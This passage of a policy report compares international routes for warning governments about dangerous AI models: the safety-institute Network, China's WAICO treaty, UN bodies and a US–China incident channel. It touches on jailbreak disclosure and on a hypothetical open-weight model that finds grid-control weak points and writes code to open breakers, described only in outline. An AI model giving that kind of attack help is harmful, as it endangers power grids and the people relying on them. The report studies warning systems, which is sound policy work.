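Institutes depend on developers for information about unreleased models, which limits what they can share. In August 2024 the American institute signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. It planned to work with the British institute on its feedback to the companies. The two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings in November and December 2024. This was closer to a warning arrangement than anything the whole Network has done, but it involved only two governments, and the companies had agreed to take part.

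Other members have begun to make similar arrangements. The Canadian institute has a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian developer, on safety research and testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. But for most members, the most capable models come from companies in other countries, and those companies have no particular reason to give them early access.

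Thurnherr asked what information the British and American institutes should share, and sorted it by the risk that sharing would reveal a company's secrets and the risk that a leak would help someone build more capable or more harmful AI.

| Default | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share with the Network | Testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
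| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, forecasts of risk, results of early tests once the model is on sale |
| Normally withhold, or share only with a trusted ally | Results before release, access to unreleased models, companies' reports of cyber incidents |

The last row lists the information that would matter most in an emergency. If the British institute found that an unreleased American model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, under this scheme it would tell the developer and perhaps the US government. Singapore and Kenya would probably hear about it after release, if at all. Thurnherr doubts that the Network in its current form is the right place for detailed incident reports, though summaries might be acceptable.

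The institutes have not published rules that match Thurnherr's proposal, but its reasoning fits how they have behaved. An institute without legal powers keeps its access only while companies trust it, and a company might share less after learning that its test results had reached ten governments. Thurnherr notes that if a government could compel companies to disclose information, its institute would need their goodwill less, and the right level of sharing might change.

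### Dropping "safety"

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The renamed centre kept its voluntary agreements with companies, but its tasks now included protecting American technology from burdensome foreign rules and assessing adversaries' AI systems. Its work therefore included testing Chinese models, which made a partnership with a Chinese institute less likely.

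The United States did not take part in the agent test in July 2025, but it remained a member. The other governments seem to have moved the Network closer to work that Washington still supported in order to keep it. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members replaced "safety" and "institutes" in the Network's name with measurement, evaluation and science. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) describes the change as part of a wider pattern. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The United States had been the Network's first chair, and Britain took over as coordinator.

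The change was smaller than it sounds, because the institutes had mostly been working together on measurement already. Neither security nor incidents had ever been the Network's main focus. But governments had at least mentioned monitoring harms in the Seoul Statement, and a network for measurement science has less reason to take that up.

The network's work in 2026 matched its new name. In February, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed points on which members agreed, for example that evaluators should state their purpose and let others repeat their tests. Its open questions included what information evaluators should share and what they should withhold, which is central to this report's comparison. Members had not settled that question fifteen months after they first met.

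Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first best-practice guide. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best, and keeping good logs. Several of these points came from the pilot. The same ten members were listed. They planned further guidance, particularly on agents, but UK AISI's account of their plans does not include incident reporting.

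### The six questions

| Question | What the Network's documents provide | What members have done |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report? | No trigger; monitoring incidents is one possible activity | Reported on tests that they had planned together |
| Who must send it? | Nobody | Institutes that ran the models sent results to the others |
| Who receives it? | Other members, by implication | Members first, then the public |
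| How fast? | No deadline | Presented the pilot's results in the month the tests ended |
| What stays confidential? | Each government judges what is "appropriate" | Withheld the link between models and results in later tests |
| What happens next? | No procedure | Discussed the results and wrote guidance on testing |

Members of the Network are not required to notify each other of AI incidents. If a model helped someone attack a hospital in Lyon, for example, the founding texts would not oblige the French institute to tell the Canadian one, and the Canadian institute would have no right to ask. Thurnherr suggested in 2025 that members begin by agreeing on what counts as an AI incident, which would carry little risk and make a reporting system easier to set up later. The guidance members have completed since then is about testing.

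The network's members are named institutes whose technical staff have worked through each other's data. The Action Plan has not produced such a group. Someone in Singapore who was worried about a model would know whom to call in London. An informal warning is therefore much more likely to arrive and be understood, though it still depends on that person deciding to call and on what the developer allows.

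ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 post from the Canadian institute's home ministry, gives practical advice on handling sensitive findings. It separates what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies and developers. Evaluators could publish a general description of a jailbreak and send the working method securely to the developer or to government institutions such as the Network's members, so that the public warning doesn't teach people how to carry out the attack. The post is only advice, and the protocols for deciding when to share with each audience still have to be worked out. If a Canadian tester found a way around the safeguards of Alibaba's Qwen, the advice would support telling Alibaba and the Network's other nine members. CnAISDA would hear about it only if the tester or Alibaba chose to tell it.

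## 2025 to 2026: the World AI Cooperation Organization, from proposal to treaty

While the Network's ten members were comparing test methods, China was recruiting governments for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a larger body founded on a treaty. Unlike the Action Plan and the Network's documents, a treaty can oblige states to act. But as far as published accounts show, the Agreement that governments signed in Shanghai in July 2026 does not oblige them to warn other countries about dangerous AI. Dealing with AI risks is one of WAICO's purposes, but its assigned work is mainly about access to AI, training and standards.

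### From proposal to signature

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Action Plan came out the same day. According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), Li argued that countries had to work together on governance for AI to develop for the good of all.

President Xi Jinping raised the proposal at the leaders' meeting of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. Six of the Network's ten members belong to APEC, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, so some of the leaders there already had their own arrangement. By 17 June 2026, when the Chinese government presented a white paper on global governance, China was speeding up preparations for the organization and inviting all parties to join, according to a Xinhua report in Fudan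 University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

Representatives of 29 countries signed the Agreement on 16 July 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the other signers, along with a deputy chief of staff from the Russian president's office. MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts 12 Asian and 10 African signatories, which leaves seven from Latin America and Europe. The United States, Canada and Australia did not sign.

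Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, adds Brazil, South Africa, Serbia, Kenya and most ASEAN members to the list of signatories. Kenya also belongs to the Network. China does not ask members to choose between the two, and a Chinese-language Xinhua report on the signing stressed that joining WAICO would not affect a country's cooperation with anyone else.

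The World AI Conference opened the next day and ran until 20 July. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) presents the Agreement as one of its major outcomes, alongside results in technology and industry. Official representatives came from 102 countries and international organisations, so most of the delegations represented governments or organisations that had not signed the Agreement. The conference also drew 1,568 experts and 11 winners of the Turing Award, the Nobel Prize or the Fields Medal.

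Eight more governments signed two weeks later, bringing the total to 37. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 38 founding members, so one more government probably signed with less publicity.

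### Status in December 2026

Under Article 15, according to Magliveras, the WAICO Agreement enters into force only after three ratifications, and a state that signs a treaty subject to ratification is not yet bound by it. Chinese announcements in July nevertheless made the organization sound fully established. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported its creation on 17 July, the day Xi announced it to the conference.

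The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, voted to ratify the Agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. Three days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that China was the first country to ratify.

Next, on 18 November, Russia's government published a resolution accepting the Agreement, signed by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, according to the Russian state news site Vesti. Acceptance normally has the same legal effect as ratification. The resolution instructs Russia's foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, so China apparently keeps the official record of who has joined.

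By early December there was no news of a third state ratifying, so the Agreement was probably not yet in force, though a smaller signatory could have ratified without attracting attention abroad. In November, Guo and a commentary in the Economic Daily, a state newspaper, both used the word 筹建, "preparing to establish", for the stage WAICO had reached, which also suggests that it was not yet operating. One more ratification, from any of the 36 other signatories, would be enough to bring the Agreement into force.

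A threshold of three states is low but has a good precedent. The 1986 nuclear accident convention also needed only three, and it took effect a month after governments adopted it. The number of members at the start matters more for WAICO, because it will have a voting council, while the convention sets duties that apply among its members however few they are.

### What the Agreement contains

The Foreign Ministry's announcement summarises the Agreement but does not reproduce its articles. The article numbers and terms given here come from Magliveras's August 2026 analysis, and the treaty's wording may be more precise.

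Article 2 lists four purposes. The first three are to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, to expand cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, and to narrow the gap between countries by making AI technology and services easier to obtain. The fourth is to "collectively address AI risks, challenges and impacts" while promoting safe and trustworthy AI. Shorter summaries from the Russian agency Sputnik and from a communications body of post-Soviet states, in RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), are consistent with this.

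The purpose on risks is broad enough to cover almost anything governments might do about dangerous AI, including warning each other. WAICO's work would depend more on Article 3, which lists six functions and limits the organisation to civilian AI.

| Function in Article 3 | Possible use for risk information |
|---|---|
| Match supply and demand for AI among members | None |
| Cooperate on building members' AI capacity | Training could help poorer members test models and understand warnings |
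| Align strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and share best practices | Common test methods, or a common form for describing incidents |
| Cooperate on science and technology, and encourage an open-source ecosystem | A way to spread fixes for flaws in open-weight models |
| Promote global AI governance and convergence with the UN's work | A route for taking a warning scheme to the UN |
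| Cooperate with other international organisations | A basis for exchanges with outside bodies |

The six functions include neither incident notification nor joint monitoring. Every use in the right-hand column would require a further decision by the members, who could carry out all six functions without telling each other about any dangerous model. The closest function is the one on standards and best practices, which repeats what China offered at the UN in 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* files the treaty under "Design and testing standards", which seems too broad because testing is not among the functions.

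The nuclear and health treaties cover six questions about reporting, and the Agreement partly covers one of them, who receives the reports. WAICO will have a Secretariat in Shanghai, which could receive them. Magliveras describes no rules on what would trigger a report, who would have to send it, how fast, what would stay confidential or what would happen next.

The civilian limit could also let a government avoid discussing an operation by calling it a military or intelligence matter outside WAICO's scope. The Claude Code espionage case, for example, involved a civilian tool used in what was arguably not a civilian operation.

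The Agreement creates only a Council and a Secretariat. All members sit on the Council, which makes the decisions and elects its chairperson at an annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Magliveras notes that the chairperson's powers are undefined and expects the Council's rules of procedure to define them. Because the Council meets only once a year, the Secretariat would have to handle urgent warnings, as the staff of the IAEA and WHO do, and would need people on call at night.

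Article 9 allows WAICO several sources of income. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the contribution classes of the UN's Universal Postal Union, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also take members' ability to pay into account. Outside governments, international organisations, companies and individuals may contribute if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. WAICO may also earn revenue from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean paid services.

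Company donations would create a conflict of interest for an organisation that received reports about dangerous models, since some of the donors might have built those models. The safeguard in Article 9 would probably stop donations with conditions attached. It would do less to keep the Secretariat impartial if it had to decide whether an incident was serious enough to report while relying on the company involved for next year's donation.

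Under Article 17, a member must give at least a year's written notice to withdraw and remains liable for existing obligations, such as unpaid contributions. If members ever accepted a duty to report incidents, this clause would prevent a government from escaping that duty by withdrawing on the day something went wrong.

### How many votes it takes

The Council's voting rule determines how easily members could add a warning system, and who could add one. Under Article 7, a session needs two-thirds of all members for a quorum. The Council decides by consensus, but if members cannot reach it "after every effort has been exhausted", a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough.

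Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would carry a decision in an organisation of 29 members, and one vote in an organisation of three. Both figures look one too low under the rule as he describes it. With 29 members, the two-thirds quorum is 20, and two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so a proposal needs 14 votes. With three members, the quorum is two, and one vote would be only half, so both must agree.

His figures work if one of the members present abstains. Voting rules of this type usually exclude abstentions, so 13 votes out of 19 would be enough, as would one out of one. The Agreement may define "present and voting" differently, which could change the result.

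| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member attends and votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

China has no veto under this rule. If all 38 signatories ratified and attended, China would need 12 allies to block a proposal. At a poorly attended session, 18 governments, fewer than half the membership, could set up a reporting system over the objections of eight others. They would first have to try for consensus, which gives reluctant members plenty of time to weaken the proposal.

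The early period is more worrying. If Laos became the third state to ratify, China and Russia could form a quorum alone. If Laos attended and voted against them, their two votes would still be exactly two-thirds. The two governments could adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, create the first subsidiary bodies and rule on applications from new members. States that ratified later would inherit those decisions.

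Magliveras fears that WAICO could in effect become a bilateral arrangement if ratifications remain few, and that some members might then leave. The danger is real, but China could avoid it by postponing important decisions until more signatories have ratified. Magliveras mentions no rule that would require China to wait, but it wants a large membership, and an organisation that Beijing and Moscow had visibly designed alone would appeal less to Brazil or Indonesia.

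### Could the Council add a warning system?

Articles 5(3) and 6(1) allow the Council to create subsidiary bodies as necessary, so in principle it could set up an incident centre in Shanghai without any parliament having to vote again. Each member would name a contact point, and together they would agree on a standard form and decide which events to report. The centre would fall under the organization's purpose of addressing AI risks collectively, and the form under its function of aligning rules and standards.

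Such a centre could receive warnings, but it is much less clear that members would have to send any. A subsidiary body normally has no more power than the organ that created it, and Magliveras cites no article that lets the Council place new duties on members. By contrast, WHO's constitution lets its assembly of member states adopt disease regulations that bind every member that does not opt out. WAICO would probably need an amendment or a separate agreement to require warnings, and each government would then have to accept it.

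Magliveras leaves more room for binding rules. He suggests that WAICO could issue legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. If it did, he argues, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, could hardly leave WAICO out of its deliberations. He notes that UN initiatives like the Dialogue cannot produce binding regulation themselves. His argument requires that the Council have the legal power to bind members, which he mostly assumes, and that members want binding rules.

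Chinese officials have given little sign that they want WAICO to handle warnings, incidents or monitoring. The three priorities Xinhua listed for the organisation on 19 July mention sharing best practices but none of these functions. The priorities are to build capacity through policy exchange, technical cooperation, training and joint research; to match countries that have AI resources with those that need them; and to support the UN and help carry out its development goals.

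The same report contains an assurance that membership will not bring "unnecessary" constraints (不必要的约束和限制) on a country's AI development. A reporting duty would not have to break this promise, since the nuclear convention requires governments to report accidents and has never limited how many reactors they build. Still, some members may have signed expecting WAICO to require little of them, and they could cite the assurance to oppose compulsory reporting.

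A voluntary centre would avoid the dispute and could still give ministries in countries such as Laos and Tanzania somewhere to report problems. Its staff in Shanghai could notice when several countries reported the same one. But the centre would depend on governments choosing to report incidents that might embarrass them or their companies. The pledges that CnAISDA's members collected from Chinese developers had the same weakness.

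Article 3 gives WAICO no mandate to test models or study frontier risks, so it offers little support for Geopolitechs' prediction that the organisation would replace CnAISDA. China could use WAICO to recruit countries for a safety scheme designed elsewhere, perhaps by CnAISDA's experts.

### China's case and the objections

China's main argument is that most countries have had no say in how the world governs AI. The Economic Daily wrote that developing countries are seriously under-represented, and that governance is still fragmented and lags behind the technology. Xi called WAICO an answer to "the call of the Global South". Guterres told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought WAICO could become a leading international institution.

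The argument is good, and membership figures support it. The Network has one African member and none from Latin America, while ten African countries signed the Agreement on the first day. WAICO also has an admission rule, which the Network lacks. Article 10 of the Agreement opens membership to all states without criteria, although the Council must approve applications.

Representation also matters for warnings, because a country outside every arrangement has no right to be told about a danger and no established contact to ask. WAICO's members include many of the countries where people build on Chinese open-weight models. If Chinese engineers found a flaw in one of those models, WAICO's members would be a better group to warn than the Network's.

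Speed is another point in China's favour. Magliveras notes that the Council of Europe concluded a treaty on AI and human rights in September 2024 and that, when he wrote, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it. Governments signed WAICO's Agreement less than a year after Li proposed the organization, and China and Russia had both accepted it four months after the signing. However, a treaty that imposes few obligations is easier to ratify, and the Council of Europe's treaty deals with human rights, on which governments have more to lose.

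Magliveras calls WAICO "a project devised and so far executed by one state". China proposed it, invited the signatories, will host the headquarters and receives the notices of acceptance. He also cites A. Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, who suggests that China will use WAICO's work to influence UN discussions, and A. Sytnik of a Russian council of experts on BRICS, who sees WAICO as a possible offshoot of BRICS. The BRICS members issued their own statement on AI governance in 2025.

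China's defenders can reply that international organisations often begin with one determined sponsor and that this one gives every member an equal vote. That reply works for formal decisions but less well for confidential information, whose protection depends on who runs the office. If Brazil's government learned how to get past the safeguards of a widely used model, it would want to know who could read the method before sending it to Shanghai, and an equal vote in the annual session would do little to reassure it. Rules on confidentiality and a Secretariat staffed from many countries would help, but Magliveras's account of the Agreement includes neither.

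Apart from China, few of the leading AI powers have joined WAICO. Magliveras expects some never to join, such as the European Union, because it already has its own binding AI law. That explanation seems weak, since the EU joined the Network with that law in place. Distrust of China is a more likely obstacle, along with the fact that Western governments already have channels to each other. Without these members, WAICO could not learn about a dangerous unreleased American model from the government best placed to know about it. Its members would hear of the danger when the public did, unless one of them also had a contact in the Network, as Kenya does.

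This limits what WAICO could do about warnings, but it could still be useful because companies in China build frontier AI. A scheme in which Chinese authorities alerted 37 other governments to flaws in Chinese models would cover a large share of the AI systems that those countries use. China would send most of the warnings and bear most of the embarrassment, while many of the recipients would have little to report in return. The nuclear convention has a similar imbalance, since some of its parties have no reactors. Countries with reactors joined anyway, partly because their neighbours had reactors too. China would have less to gain from a WAICO scheme, because it would leave out the United States.

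The remaining objection is that WAICO puts development before safety. Xinhua's list of priorities supports this objection, as does Guo's statement in November that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. China can answer that the members asked for this focus, and that a government without trained testers cannot do much with a technical warning.

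The point about testers applies to raw test results, but much less to a plain notice that a named model has a serious flaw and that a corrected version is available. A hospital manager in Nairobi could act on such a notice the same afternoon, even if no one at the hospital had yet attended a training course in Shanghai.

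## December 2026: where a warning about a dangerous AI system would go

On 5 December 2026, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that unreleased AI models, in separate tests by each company, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public, and American officials briefed Britain. There is no public sign that anyone briefed China. The findings were risk information because other countries could have used them to protect themselves.

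### Who heard about the weak cryptography, and how

In their joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published, the companies wrote that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses and consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, saying only that they made them "in recent months". Officials may therefore have known for weeks or months before the first public warning. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

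| Who learned | Route | When |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Reports from Anthropic and OpenAI | "Promptly" after discoveries that the companies have not dated |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Classified channels with its American partner | By 3 December |
| Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | A briefing; it did not say from whom | By 3 December |
| The public, and apparently China | Notices from the National Security Agency (NSA) and other US bodies, then the companies' statement | 2 and 5 December |

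On 2 December the NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. One reason it gave was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in current use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that his agency had learned of the discovery through classified channels, and referred them to the NSA for questions about who had made it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote "Yes, we were briefed on something" in a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that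 Australian agencies also called for a faster move. Nobody has said whether those agencies were briefed privately too.

The briefing made a practical difference to Britain. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages. On Monday Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards themselves, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. On Wednesday the NSA urged quick action, while it and two other US bodies denied that there was an "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to tell how bad the news was, and the price of bitcoin plunged. Whitehouse could tell the British public that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Monday's paper. An official in Nairobi or Beijing who had only the public notices would have had to guess whether this was so.

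Xinhua's *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026), a report of 3 December, drew on the NSA's public notices. Beijing could still have heard earlier through a private message that left no trace. But a briefing seems unlikely, because the NSA spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and it warned in its notice that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Details of a weakness would help them decrypt it.

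China would have benefited from early notice. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two widely used families of cryptography, and China's commercial standard, SM2, uses elliptic curves. China is also still choosing its post-quantum standards, which makes American advice to migrate at once harder to follow. In September it published 119 proposals for researchers around the world to attack. By the end of November Chinese AI models had helped find 63 weaknesses in them, 25 of them critical, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026).

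The warning to Britain went from one intelligence partner to another. Neither the companies nor the NSA mentioned AI safety institutes in their statements, although the United States, Britain and Australia all belong to the Network. It is unknown whether other members, such as Japan and Kenya, heard anything early.

The companies also cited no rule that required them to report, though Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, publicly reminded them that they had committed, in what he called the White House Accord, to act responsibly. He spoke of the interests of "the American people and the world", but the only government the companies mention consulting is their own.

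### What the United Nations could do with a warning

Countries outside the intelligence partnerships might turn to the United Nations, where the General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They produce a yearly summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, which the Assembly wants to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and researchers together once a year to discuss cooperation and exchange best practices. It met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027.

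The panel resembles the scientific body that summarises climate research for governments. It can tell them that models are getting better at hacking, which is valuable because ministers in Laos and France would start from the same facts. But the panel does not test models, has no right to developers' data and has no duty to pass on urgent news. If a laboratory published a finding in December, the panel might assess it in its next summary and governments might discuss it at the next Dialogue, but attackers could have been using it for months by then.

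American opposition weakens the UN route further. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American officials don't want the UN to govern AI, so the US government, which has some of the most capable models on its territory, is among the least likely to report to a UN body.

Chinese officials, by contrast, want the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, a position Guo Jiakun of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated on 28 September 2026. Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026) reports that his colleague Mao Ning went further on 4 November, saying that governments should write new international rules on AI-related cyber risks under the UN. Such rules could include a duty to warn, but they would take years to negotiate and would have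 little effect without American consent.

A UN directory could help a government send an urgent warning sooner. Since May 2024, member states have been able to list diplomatic and technical contacts in this global directory for serious cyber incidents. Participation is voluntary, and governments created the directory for attacks on computer networks, not for dangerous abilities in AI models. Still, a Chinese official who wanted to reach a counterpart in Peru that night could look up the name there, if Peru had supplied one.

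### The alert channel between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments had discussed AI before 2026 without setting up any way to report an incident. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Vice Premier He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York as part of consultations on the economy and trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the two sides proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

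Trump and Xi approved the idea at the White House later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese State Council used the same words with "AI" in place of "SI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text evidently did not adopt it. The difference would matter only if someone argued that an incident involved ordinary AI and therefore fell outside the channel.

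A near miss at sea may have helped prompt the channel. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN report of 18 September about an American military analyst who used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, apparently that spring. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the episode to the channel. The commentary bases the link on timing, since the New York talks began two days after CNN's story.

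If the connection is real, it suggests that officials want the channel for cases like the ship, in which one government needs to tell the other quickly that an AI system made a mistake and that nobody intends an attack. Bessent similarly said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A diplomat can handle a call to prevent a war, but someone who receives a call about a flaw in a model needs different information and must be able to repeat a test.

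Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly when a model from its own country was involved in a serious incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). This suggests that the developer's home government would send the report, much as a state reports an accident at its own reactor. But EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

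The two sides disagreed from the start about what would trigger a warning. Huxiu's commentator wrote in September that the dispute was over who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security, and whether one government could set the threshold alone. China insisted on reciprocity and had not said which office would answer a call. A private commentator may not know the state of the negotiations, but neither government has published a definition that would settle the question.

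Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. As of 5 December, there was no public sign that the alert channel was working.

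A journalist asked Guo in September whether China was changing its position, since the channel seemed closer to the American preference for limited alerts between particular governments than to China's broad multilateral plans. He answered that China would keep in touch with Washington through the dialogue and that the UN should remain the main channel. China can do both, but its most concrete agreement on AI warnings is with the United States, which has joined none of China's proposals.

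### A finding in Shanghai

Suppose a tester at Shanghai AI Laboratory finds that an open-weight model from a Chinese company gives serious help with attacks on power grids. With the right prompts, the model identifies weak points in substation control software and writes code to open the breakers. People have downloaded the model millions of times, and firms in Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia have built products on it. As far as the tester knows, nobody has used it in an attack.

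The tester's obvious first step is to tell the developer. The laboratory recently did much the same when its researchers used their own AI model to find weaknesses in three of the 119 proposed Chinese encryption standards and notified the designers. That case was less dangerous because nobody was relying on those proposals yet. The developer of the grid-hacking model can publish a safer version but cannot recall the old one, so grid operators abroad also need to hear about the problem.

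CnAISDA has no duty or power to pass on the finding, but Xue Lan or Andrew Yao could call someone in London or Singapore the same afternoon. They would only need to name the model and suggest testing it on grid-control software. Because the model is public, a foreign institute wouldn't need Shanghai's prompts, and British testers could download the model and check within days.

The Network's documents would not oblige the British to tell its other nine members, though the British probably would. They would probably also tell the NCSC, which advises British grid operators. From there the news would pass between close partners, as the cryptography warning did, and might never reach Brazil.

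A warning sent through WAICO would reach more of the countries that need it. Brazil and Kenya have both signed the Agreement, and one message from Shanghai to all the signatories would cover many of the places where people use Chinese open-weight models. But the Agreement is apparently not yet in force, and warning members is not among WAICO's functions. Even after three ratifications bring it into force, the Secretariat would have no procedure to follow until the Council, which meets once a year, decided on one.

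The channel to Washington might not apply, because a laboratory result is not obviously an "incident" if no one has been harmed. If an attacker later used the model to black out part of Texas, Beijing would have good reason to call, both to help and to make clear that the Chinese state was not responsible, but the warning would come too late to prevent the attack. The nuclear convention avoids this problem by covering likely releases as well as actual ones.

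The table sets the six questions from the nuclear and health treaties against each route.

| Question | CnAISDA | WAICO | The Network | UN panel and Dialogue | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report? | No trigger | No trigger | No trigger | No trigger; the panel reviews existing research | "Incidents", with no public definition; perhaps not a test result |
| Who must send it? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, and China is not a member | Nobody | The government whose country's model is involved, on Bessent's account; no published duty |
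| Who receives it? | Whoever its experts choose to call | The Secretariat, once it exists | The institute that takes the call, then perhaps the others | Everyone | Washington |
| How fast? | Hours, if somebody calls | No deadline | No deadline | Up to a year | "Prompt", with no limit in hours |
| What stays confidential? | Left to the caller | No known rule | Each government decides | Little, since the summaries are public | No published rule |
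| What happens next? | No procedure | No procedure | Members could repeat the test | Discussion at a yearly meeting | No published procedure |

Personal contacts would be the quickest route, alerting a few well-connected governments within a day, but they would reach the fewest of the countries at risk. The organisation with the most suitable membership would take the longest to act. The laboratory could also publish the finding, which would reach everyone at once, including anyone who wanted to attack a grid before its operators had prepared.

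### What gets in the way

The obstacles that come up most often are the American accusation that Chinese firms copy American models by training on their outputs, the fear of exposing one's own weaknesses, and the secrecy rules of both countries. They affect different kinds of exchange, so which ones matter depends on the proposal.

The copying accusation has done less damage than it might have. Three US agencies made it against six Chinese companies on 8 September, and Huxiu's commentator notes that China responded and still came to the talks twelve days later. The accusation would matter more if the two countries wanted to swap detailed test results, because those include a model's answers, which American officials accuse Chinese firms of copying. An alert doesn't need to contain any answers. Export controls on chips have similarly stayed outside the AI talks, but new American curbs came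 soon after the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected them to test the improvement in relations.

Fear of exposing weaknesses is a more serious obstacle, as the cryptography case shows. Both governments rely on encryption, and each tries to break the other's. A rival that learns only that a weakness exists knows that searching for it is worth the effort. A government that shares the mathematics gives up an intelligence advantage to make its rival safer. Most Americans would accept sharing information about a model that helps terrorists grow a pathogen, since neither government wants the terrorists to succeed, but not about a way into Chinese military communications.

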